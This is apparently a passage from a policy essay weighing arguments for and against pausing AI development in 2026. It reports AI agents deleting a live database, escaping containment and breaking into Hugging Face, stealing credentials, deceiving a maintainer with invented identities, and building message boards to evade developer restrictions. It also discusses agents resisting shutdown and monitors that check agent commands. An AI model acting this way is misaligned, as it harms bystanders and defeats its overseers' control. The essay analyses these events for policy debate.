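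Suppose a task takes an agent 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The person would spend 100 minutes approving work that might have taken two hours by hand. With ten such agents, the checking alone would take almost 17 hours. eWeek's *The Most Important Thing Jensen Huang Said at GTC 2026* similarly predicts that people in offices may become the bottleneck as AI produces drafts faster than anyone can absorb them.

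However, people can require approval for some actions and not others. ChatGPT agent researched hotels on its own but asked before booking one. In Jason Lemkin's case at Replit, an enforced check before deleting a live database would have taken seconds and saved him a lot of trouble. The room-cleaning example also leaves out the risk that the robots share a fault. If one of them mistakes a passport for litter, the other 999 may do the same. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a few models, and they repeated a bad idea at scale.

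Barnett and his co-founders would answer that such compromises won't last. They think agents that fully replace workers will be far more competitive in the long run, so companies that keep people involved will lose to companies that don't. That forecast may well be right, but it is a weak reason to remove the checks now, because a company can profit from skipping a check while someone else is harmed by the mistake. The argument does succeed against requiring approval at every step, so anyone who wants human approval has to say which steps should require it.

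### Learning through use

Barnett writes that planes, cars, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them in ordinary conditions, problems came to light, and engineers fixed the next version. In his account, long periods of abstract thought contributed little, and narrow laboratory experiments usually weren't enough. If AI develops in the same way, a halt would interrupt the process that would make it safe.

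The Replit incident fits this argument well. After one customer, Jason Lemkin, complained publicly, the company separated test databases from live ones, and no one had to stop building agents. The mistake also did little lasting harm, since Lemkin recovered his data, and it affected someone who had chosen to use the product.

Other mistakes are harder to undo, and they affect people who never chose to take part. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not guarantee that nobody had kept a copy of the private evaluation data that agents had put in a public dataset. The moderator of DseWiki cannot recover six weeks of lost evenings. The members of a gym had no say in whether one man's agent interfered with their waiting list. Later improvements to agents would do little to justify harming people who had not agreed to the risk.

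Learning through use also requires somebody to notice the fault. The first two victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, and Anthropic found the earliest attack about three months late. More deployment would not have helped if nobody was reading the logs. Barnett's own examples also involved a good deal of outside control. Regulators certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and independent investigators study serious crashes. This system let airlines keep flying while making sure that they learned from crashes.

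Another objection, from a reader of Barnett's essay, is that if society adapts to a technology by using it, a faster pace leaves less time to adapt to each version before the next. Supporters of speed can reply that frequent small releases are easier to absorb than one big jump after a long pause. That is a good argument for gradual deployment but a weaker one for acceleration, which gives people less time to find and fix each version's faults.

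Sacks wants product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, to discipline AI companies in place of an approval process. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. Liability would shift the cost of harm from bystanders to developers without slowing down developers who cause none. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and when Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know which model had attacked it. A company that never notices a break-in will not sue, and compensation after the fact does not help when money cannot repair the harm.

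### Defenders and attackers

The July break-in also gave supporters of open models their best example. According to Hugging Face, its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the attacker had done, the security team first sent long logs of its actions to frontier models through commercial services. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the frontier models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

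The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Its analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. The stolen credentials and attack data also stayed on the company's machines, which would have been impossible with a commercial service.

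Hugging Face said that GLM analysed the logs after another system had raised an alert, but some reports gave GLM a bigger role. Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM to detect the attack, and Information Age wrote that GLM had contained OpenAI's agents where humans could not.

Supporters of open models argue from this that attackers will use capable agents and ignore usage policies, and that attacks by agents move too fast for people to analyse by hand. They conclude that defenders need equally capable agents without a supplier's filters. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, published on Hugging Face's site four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) urges companies to set up their own model before they need it. *When guardrails go wrong* (2026), a letter from DeepLearning.AI, calls the case a clear example of how open models help cyber defence. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir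 and 48 other firms then formed an Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open-weight models for defence. Information Age noted that Anthropic was absent.

An obvious objection is that attackers can download the same models and remove the safeguards. Supporters reply that serious attackers will find a capable model anyway, so restrictions mostly hamper law-abiding users. The July case supports only half of that reply. Safeguards did hamper the victim, Hugging Face, but the attack came from OpenAI's own agents, in a test the company ran with reduced filters, and not from a criminal with a downloaded model. With better containment at OpenAI, Hugging Face would not have needed to defend itself.

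Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Providers could approve security teams in advance, much as they let the UK's AI Security Institute switch off filters for its tests. This would help only companies that had applied before they were attacked, and they would still have to send passwords and attack data to an outside firm.

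The case is also weaker evidence that defenders need equally capable models than the general argument requires. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage, and GLM 5.2 was probably less capable but still good enough to analyse what had happened. Having access to a usable model mattered more than having an equally strong one. The defenders also didn't need to give GLM 5.2 much autonomy. Reading logs on a company's own servers is one of the safer jobs to give an agent, and people could check its findings before acting on them.

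### Large firms and China

Sacks's main objection to regulation is that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Audits, tests and paperwork cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. If compliance cost 5 million dollars a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns 10 million, but less than a hundredth of one percent of Anthropic's, which was running at 65 billion dollars a year in August 2026. Small firms would drop out, and a few large ones would control the technology. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

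This worry predates the summer's incidents. In August 2025, Sacks expected many specialised agents from competing firms to share the market, with open models as a check on monopoly (Fortune, 2025). A year later he called proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse" that would start as voluntary self-regulation, become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). For the same reason, he refused to suspend antitrust law for companies that want to slow down together, telling them to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel".

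Amodei replied to critics in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the laws it has backed exempt developers below a certain revenue or training budget. The existing state laws support his point. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to large frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figure for its heaviest duties. The start-up with 10 million dollars in revenue would have to grow fiftyfold to reach either threshold, so the claim that these two laws crush start-ups is mostly wrong.

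Sacks has a better case against thresholds based on computing power. In October he criticised a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more firms every year. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 3 million in a decade. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks accepted some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On this point, he and Amodei disagree mainly about which companies the rules should cover.

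They were further apart again by the end of November, when Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. Sacks answered that large labs could absorb the fixed costs, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counter with the long-standing worry that small downloadable models can be dangerous too, because users can remove their safeguards. Exempting small firms therefore helps competition but sacrifices some safety. Kahn doubts that regulation is very burdensome. He observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although a sandwich shop there faces more federal rules than an AI lab does.

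Sacks also argues that an American approval agency would leave models waiting in long queues while China, which would not accept the same constraints, moved ahead. He told The Hugh Hewitt Show that a country that falls behind finds it hard to catch up, because developers build on the most popular platform and then stay there. On this view, a rule that makes American agents slower or more awkward to use puts the United States at a disadvantage that lasts long after the rule is gone.

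Kahn replies that China already has stricter laws than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while keeping strict rules on nuclear material. Neither point shows how China would respond to limits on frontier models, and labelling rules are much less burdensome than an approval process.

The Hugging Face case fits awkwardly into a story about two rival camps. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which then defended itself with help from a Chinese model. The company was safer that week because a Chinese developer had published its work. Sacks could also fairly say that the case supports his warning, since the company turned to the Chinese model only after American ones had refused the job.

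## The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause, including PauseAI and several of the field's best-known scientists, think a capable enough agent could do so much damage that engineers would have no chance to correct it and try again. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, expects engineers to make agents safe by watching them fail in ordinary use, as they did with planes. Supporters disagree about what should stop and when it could start again.

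### What should stop, and until when

PauseAI has published one of the most detailed demands for a pause. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, and the Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). After an attack on Sam Altman in spring 2026, reporters found that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. The group condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

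In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would cover any model that had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. All UN member states would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and deployments. Narrow systems, such as software that helps diagnose cancer from images, could continue. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Several labs had passed GPT-4 by then, so the new wording will stay relevant for longer, but it is less clear about which models it covers.

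The group wants a treaty because it doesn't expect any country to hold back alone for long. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said in SBS News' *'We're not ready'* that the group was trying to bring Europe, Canada, Australia and a few others into a coalition first. Its protests are growing slowly. PauseAI (2026) counted just over 300 people at a London march in February, which it called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds at another in November.

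The *Statement on Superintelligence* has far more supporters and would stop much less. The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures. The signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Moore wants developers to build powerful AI tools rapidly, as long as they are not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both comments appear in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

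A lab could comply with the *Statement* and still train models much stronger than GPT-4, provided it was not trying to build superintelligence. The threshold for superintelligence is uncertain. The *Statement* defines it as outperforming humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's release uses "most". A model that beat every human at two thirds of tasks would meet only the second definition.

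Senator Sanders made a broader and less precise request. On August 10, 2026, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to "pause AI development", without giving an end date or saying which models he meant. He based most of his case on the companies' own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling, or delay deployment, when its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025, Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and OpenAI promised to halt at a "critical" threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued that AI had reached that threshold.

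He overstated some of the evidence. Anthropic's and Meta's models did not escape control the way OpenAI's did; a contractor had left them connected to the internet. But he was at least partly right about the threshold. Eight days later, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules.

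On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a clearer end point. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban and reported that OpenAI released Astra the same day.

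### The lawsuit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking a court-ordered pause. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently doing or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

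The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
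- deploying agents that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that may slip out of their makers' hands

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or comfort. To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost their own money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the four groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible.

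The complaint about hacking looks like the strongest of the five, because breaking into computers is already a crime and agents have done it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) adds incidents from the autumn to those of the summer, alleging that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a judge who accepted all of this could order better containment and monitoring without stopping development. The plaintiffs probably need the claims about future catastrophe to get a full halt, but no statute forbids building a general intelligence.

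Advocates of a pause support their claims about the danger by quoting AI companies and their leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of the future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they are weaker evidence of its size. Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, and companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of.

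By November 13, the day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. Two other cases seek narrower limits. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sought to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

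### The burden of proof

The main argument for a pause is that nobody can yet make agents reliably do what people intend, the possible harm grows as agents become more capable, and some of that harm is permanent. The plaintiffs make the first two claims almost word for word in their complaint. Advocates conclude that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous. The *Statement* also puts this burden on them, because its prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely.

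Good evidence supports the first premise, since the models that broke into other organisations had received their usual safety training. How alarming the failures are depends on how often agents run. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have more than 40 break-ins daily. The rate would surely differ in ordinary work, where agents are not told to attack anything and more safeguards are on. Still, a company can run thousands of copies of an agent, so "almost always reliable" is a weaker assurance for software than for a human employee.

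The second premise needs more care, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong but may also go wrong less often. If each new generation failed half as often but each failure did three times the damage, expected harm would rise by half. With one and a half times the damage, it would fall by a quarter. Barnett thinks models are getting better at following users' wishes, and supporters of a pause have no long record of failure rates to refute him with. But they can point to the worst case. The agent that broke into a gym's booking system and the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved in broadly similar ways, and the second group did far more harm because they were better at breaking in.

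The case for a pause rests mainly on the risk of irreversible harm. Replit learned from the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, and the damage was tolerable. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and an engineered pandemic would do terrible harm even if it exposed a flaw in a safety test. Supporters of a pause can accept everything Barnett writes about planes and elevators and still argue that AI is different, because no plane crash could kill everyone.

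But the size of the risk matters even when the harm is irreversible. If advanced AI would prevent every death, a delay breaks even only if it cuts extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points for each year it lasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 percent, in a post quoted on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page. If a ten-year pause cut that risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, the reduction would be 0.8 points a year, slightly more than the pause needs to break even. On Barnett's much lower estimate of the risk, the same pause falls far short. The burden-of-proof argument is a way to decide when nobody can settle which estimate is right. Its supporters would rather risk a needless delay than an avoidable catastrophe, and their critics reply that deaths during a needless delay are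 also irreversible.

### Arguments against agents themselves

Some researchers object to autonomy more than to capability. Margaret Mitchell and her three co-authors argue in a 2025 paper that risk rises as users give up control. All four worked at Hugging Face at the time, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company.

One of their examples is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A system with authority to respond would not have waited for that check. The same reasoning applies to smaller matters. An agent that may send emails can leak a private message, and one that can also write and run code can find ways to leak it that the developer never considered.

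The claim holds best when everything else stays equal. At Meta, an agent that only gave advice still led an engineer to expose user data, so low autonomy did not prevent harm. Giving up control can also make people safer, as with a car's automatic emergency brake, which works because it does not wait for the driver. Mitchell and her colleagues have a stronger case with general-purpose agents, because an agent with a code terminal is not limited to one task like a brake and can do almost anything its access allows.

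They do not oppose all agents. In *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*, a March 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review, they repeated the warning and recommended open systems that outsiders can inspect, such as smolagents, Hugging Face's own software for building agents. Their position is therefore closer to a permanent limit on one kind of system than to a general pause.

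*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) goes further and questions whether advanced AI needs to be agentic at all. The paper argues that danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. An agent trained with rewards may learn to pursue them by any available route. It may also resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it cannot achieve that goal while off.

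Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have one part that produces theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. It would have no goals of its own. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, but the system would not try to get the drug approved. It could also check agents. Before an agent ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and other software would block the command if that chance was too high.

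The obvious weakness of Bengio's design is that users can build an agent out of a system that only answers questions. Auto-GPT turned GPT-4 into an agent in 2023, so the design also depends on controlling who can use the system and what they connect it to. Another problem, a commercial one, is that people would still have to run the experiments and build the factories, even though Scientist AI would be much broader than AlphaFold, the kind of tool that Barnett doubts will transform medicine by itself.

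Bengio acted on the proposal in June 2025 by launching LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build Scientist AI. In October he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In the comment that Hardin published, Bengio wrote that researchers must first learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which would allow a safe advance towards superintelligence. In his letter, Sanders quoted Bengio's remark that the incidents of summer 2026 "should serve as a wake-up call".

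### Jobs, power and harms that already exist

Another argument for a pause is that agents could put many people out of work even if they always did what their owners wanted. In a February 2026 speech, Sanders warned of mass unemployment and deeper inequality, with nearly 100 million jobs at risk, according to Gairola (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*. That number deserves little weight because it matches an October 2025 estimate by Sanders's committee staff, who had asked ChatGPT which occupations AI could replace. The worry about job losses is harder to dismiss, since the founders of Mechanize openly say they want agents to take over entire jobs.

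Fournes makes the same argument for PauseAI. "If you automate all the work then how will you keep people fed?" he asked SBS News. He wondered whether governments would provide a basic income and complained that the companies kept racing without answering such questions.

One argument for a pause is that a few executives are making decisions that belong to everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders used it in March to support his data centre bill, objecting in words published by his office to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy and democracy. In *Pause World*, Holly Elmore expects a treaty to change the question from how much developers can build to how much they should. She thinks even an agreement between only the United States and China would represent more of the world's people than the current race does.

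These arguments have brought in groups that had little to do with AI safety. The partners in a national walkout to "Freeze AI" on October 20 included National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. The organisers, Irreplaceable, accused AI companies of stealing people's work, damaging the climate and surveilling communities, and also warned that AI could kill everyone. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that activists at the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters also wanted Congress to write more thoughtful rules.

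The alliance is useful for winning votes, but its members could split once a pause began. If researchers found a way to make agents perfectly obedient, the argument from loss of control would largely disappear, while the argument about jobs would get stronger because employers would have one less reason to keep human staff. A nurse worried about replacement and a scientist worried about extinction would then want different things. The second condition in the *Statement*, strong public buy-in, allows for both concerns, since the public could refuse a safe system that it expected to make most people poorer.

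A pause in training is also an indirect way to protect workers, because employers could keep extending existing agents to more jobs during the pause. Taxes, labour law and limits on particular uses would address the harm more directly. Supporters can fairly answer that such laws take years to pass and that a pause would give legislators time to write them.

### When a pause would end

Critics have objected most to the lack of conditions for resuming development. In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI systems that design their own successors. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, read the report as a call for a worldwide pause. He asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development could restart, and who would verify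 it. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause needs answers to such questions but had not given any. Hahn wrote that without them, a pause is "merely a deferral".

The objection applies to some proposals more than others. Sanders's letter has no condition for ending the pause. PauseAI would wait until people know how to build powerful models safely, but it doesn't name a test the models must pass. The *Statement* requires "broad scientific consensus", which could mean anything from two thirds of researchers to nearly all of them. The Sanders and Casar bill has the clearest condition, because anyone can check whether an agency has issued its rules. But it may be the least protective, since a hurried agency could issue weak rules and end the pause before anyone had solved the technical problem.

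The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has tried to settle who would decide when to pause. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty under which countries would pause when AI safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable. The same institutes could presumably end the pause, but they would still need a standard for acceptable risk.

Supporters can reply that drug companies aren't promised an approval date. A company has to produce evidence, and if it never does, its drug stays off the market. The comparison works only partly, because drug regulators tell companies in advance what kind of trial they want. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the alignment problem has a well-defined end point at all. PauseAI wrote in its 2024 proposal that the problem might be unsolvable, in which case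 nobody should ever train such systems. This position is consistent, but anyone who supports PauseAI's pause must be ready to defend a permanent ban, despite the medical progress it might prevent.

OpenAI set the conditions for its own pause in August. It stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued, Fortune reported. Under its own rules, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the "Critical" level while it worked out further safeguards. It released Astra 16 days after the announcement. The new safeguards may have been good enough, but OpenAI made that judgment itself while wanting to sell the model.

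### What a pause would leave running, and what it might hold up

A halt in training would not switch off any existing agent, so it would not have helped the gym or the reporters whose names Gaskell leaked. During a halt, developers could still make existing models more useful by giving them better tools or running more copies. Hahn argues that a pause would not improve human judgment either. Officials and analysts already rely on current AI for their own reasoning, and over time they may lose the skill they need to govern it.

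A training pause before May, however, might have prevented much of the harm from the break-ins. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during a training run, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some proposals also cover deployment. PauseAI's agency would have to approve deployments, and the nonprofits want the court to block the deployment of more capable systems. Neither would clearly remove agents that people already use. Only a limit on autonomy, like the one Mitchell and her colleagues want, would restrict those agents.

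The objection from safety research is that people cannot study the dangers of advanced models without having them. Since 2023, Anthropic has given this as a reason for building frontier systems. A method that works on a weak model may fail on one that can recognise when it is being tested, so researchers limited to today's models might spend a long pause developing methods that do not work on later ones.

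Supporters reply that researchers already have plenty to study in current models. Agents have invented identities to deceive a software maintainer and have built message boards to get around their developers' restrictions, and nobody can yet reliably prevent either. A pause would let researchers work on these failures before the next model replaced the one they were studying. That seems right for the first few years, but the objection gets stronger after that, because researchers will have learned most of what they can from the old models.

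A broad pause could also block the safer designs that its supporters want. Under PauseAI's 2024 proposal, Bengio would need the new agency's permission to train Scientist AI if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as with any other powerful general model.

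## The case for a coordinated slowdown, made from inside AI companies

Most of the people who demanded a pause worked outside the leading AI companies. In June 2026, the companies that sell agents began to ask for a slowdown, which would be weaker than a pause and would also apply to their competitors.

In its June 4 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic argued that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, but that one company stopping alone would not work. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

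### Why the companies want a common rule

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the building of their successors. New models then arrive faster, but people still need about as long to test each one. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model and three to test it. A rival that skips the tests finishes in 12 months instead of 15, saving a fifth of the time. If AI help cuts the building time to three months, skipping the tests saves half. The temptation to skip tests therefore grows as AI gets better at building AI.

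In November, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is a better measure of research speed than Claude's share of the code, which doesn't mean that Anthropic's research runs five times as fast, because writing code is only one part of research. If building went twice as fast in the example, a company could save a third of its time by skipping the tests.

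Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that competitive pressure "rewards whichever company or country is willing to move fastest". A company that tests carefully loses ground while its rivals carry on, so the field hardly slows down. The companies conclude that only a common rule can slow all of them.

They are probably right that one company's delay does little to slow the whole field, at least while several firms are within months of each other. But a single company can still accept some delay. In November, Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for a rule.

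### A letter that asked for tools

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on the tools, both technical and political, that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request was about AI that does AI research and did not cover agents that do everyday tasks such as booking hotels.

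Reports of the number of signatures differ because it grew quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 a day later, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported more than 1,290 by July 30. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on August 2.

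Anthropic's staff supplied about half of the early signatures. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening that lists 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that was 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Hardly anyone from SpaceX's AI business signed. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

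Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

Critics complained that the letter asked nothing of the people who signed it. It did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signatories of soft-pedalling. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

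Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defended the wording. He argued that people could sign even if they doubted that a slowdown was necessary yet, and that nobody can build the tools for one in the middle of an emergency. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether the world would ever have to slow AI down, but that it would be "negligent" to have no plan for doing so.

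This explains why the letter said so little, but not why the companies promised nothing alongside it. For instance, they could have given outside evaluators access without any new tool or treaty, as Anthropic agreed to do less than seven weeks later.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it released

Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also said on a podcast that slower development might give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

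The halt was smaller than his remark suggests. OpenAI paused only some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune reported, and held back its largest planned runs for longer. Axios also reported, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that the company had paused "parts" of its frontier development. OpenAI told Nolan that it had never planned to release the research model it deactivated after the attack.

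It is less clear why OpenAI resumed training. The company presumably judged that its new safeguards were enough. Axios mentioned no outside check or threshold it had to meet. Wolfe had written a few weeks earlier that individual labs should not be left to decide the pace of progress, but OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The halt may still have been genuine, because a company that stops training can still sell a model it has already trained, and OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

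Whatever OpenAI had halted, its announcements the following week are harder to reconcile with a slowdown. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on September 6, the day Pachocki published an essay calling for a slowdown, OpenAI reported that its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for each human workday. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the Astra model it had just put on sale, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

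Pachocki's essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), was nonetheless franker than anything in the July letter. He expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement and worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but thought that "broader interventions are required". This wording leaves OpenAI considerable discretion, since a lab could agree with all of it and still scale at maximum speed for a few more months.

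Pachocki also said that OpenAI believed it could make its models better at mathematics, but gave priority to automating AI research, including research on alignment. He wants AI to help make AI safe, since people alone may not keep up. This choice makes the problem worse because, as *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues, a system able to do alignment research looks very similar to one able to build its own successor. OpenAI is therefore working towards the ability it wants to slow down, because it hopes the same ability will solve the problem.

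### Amodei's September call

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving and accused both the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Amodei published his own call for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

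In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that safeguards don't improve much in the meantime.

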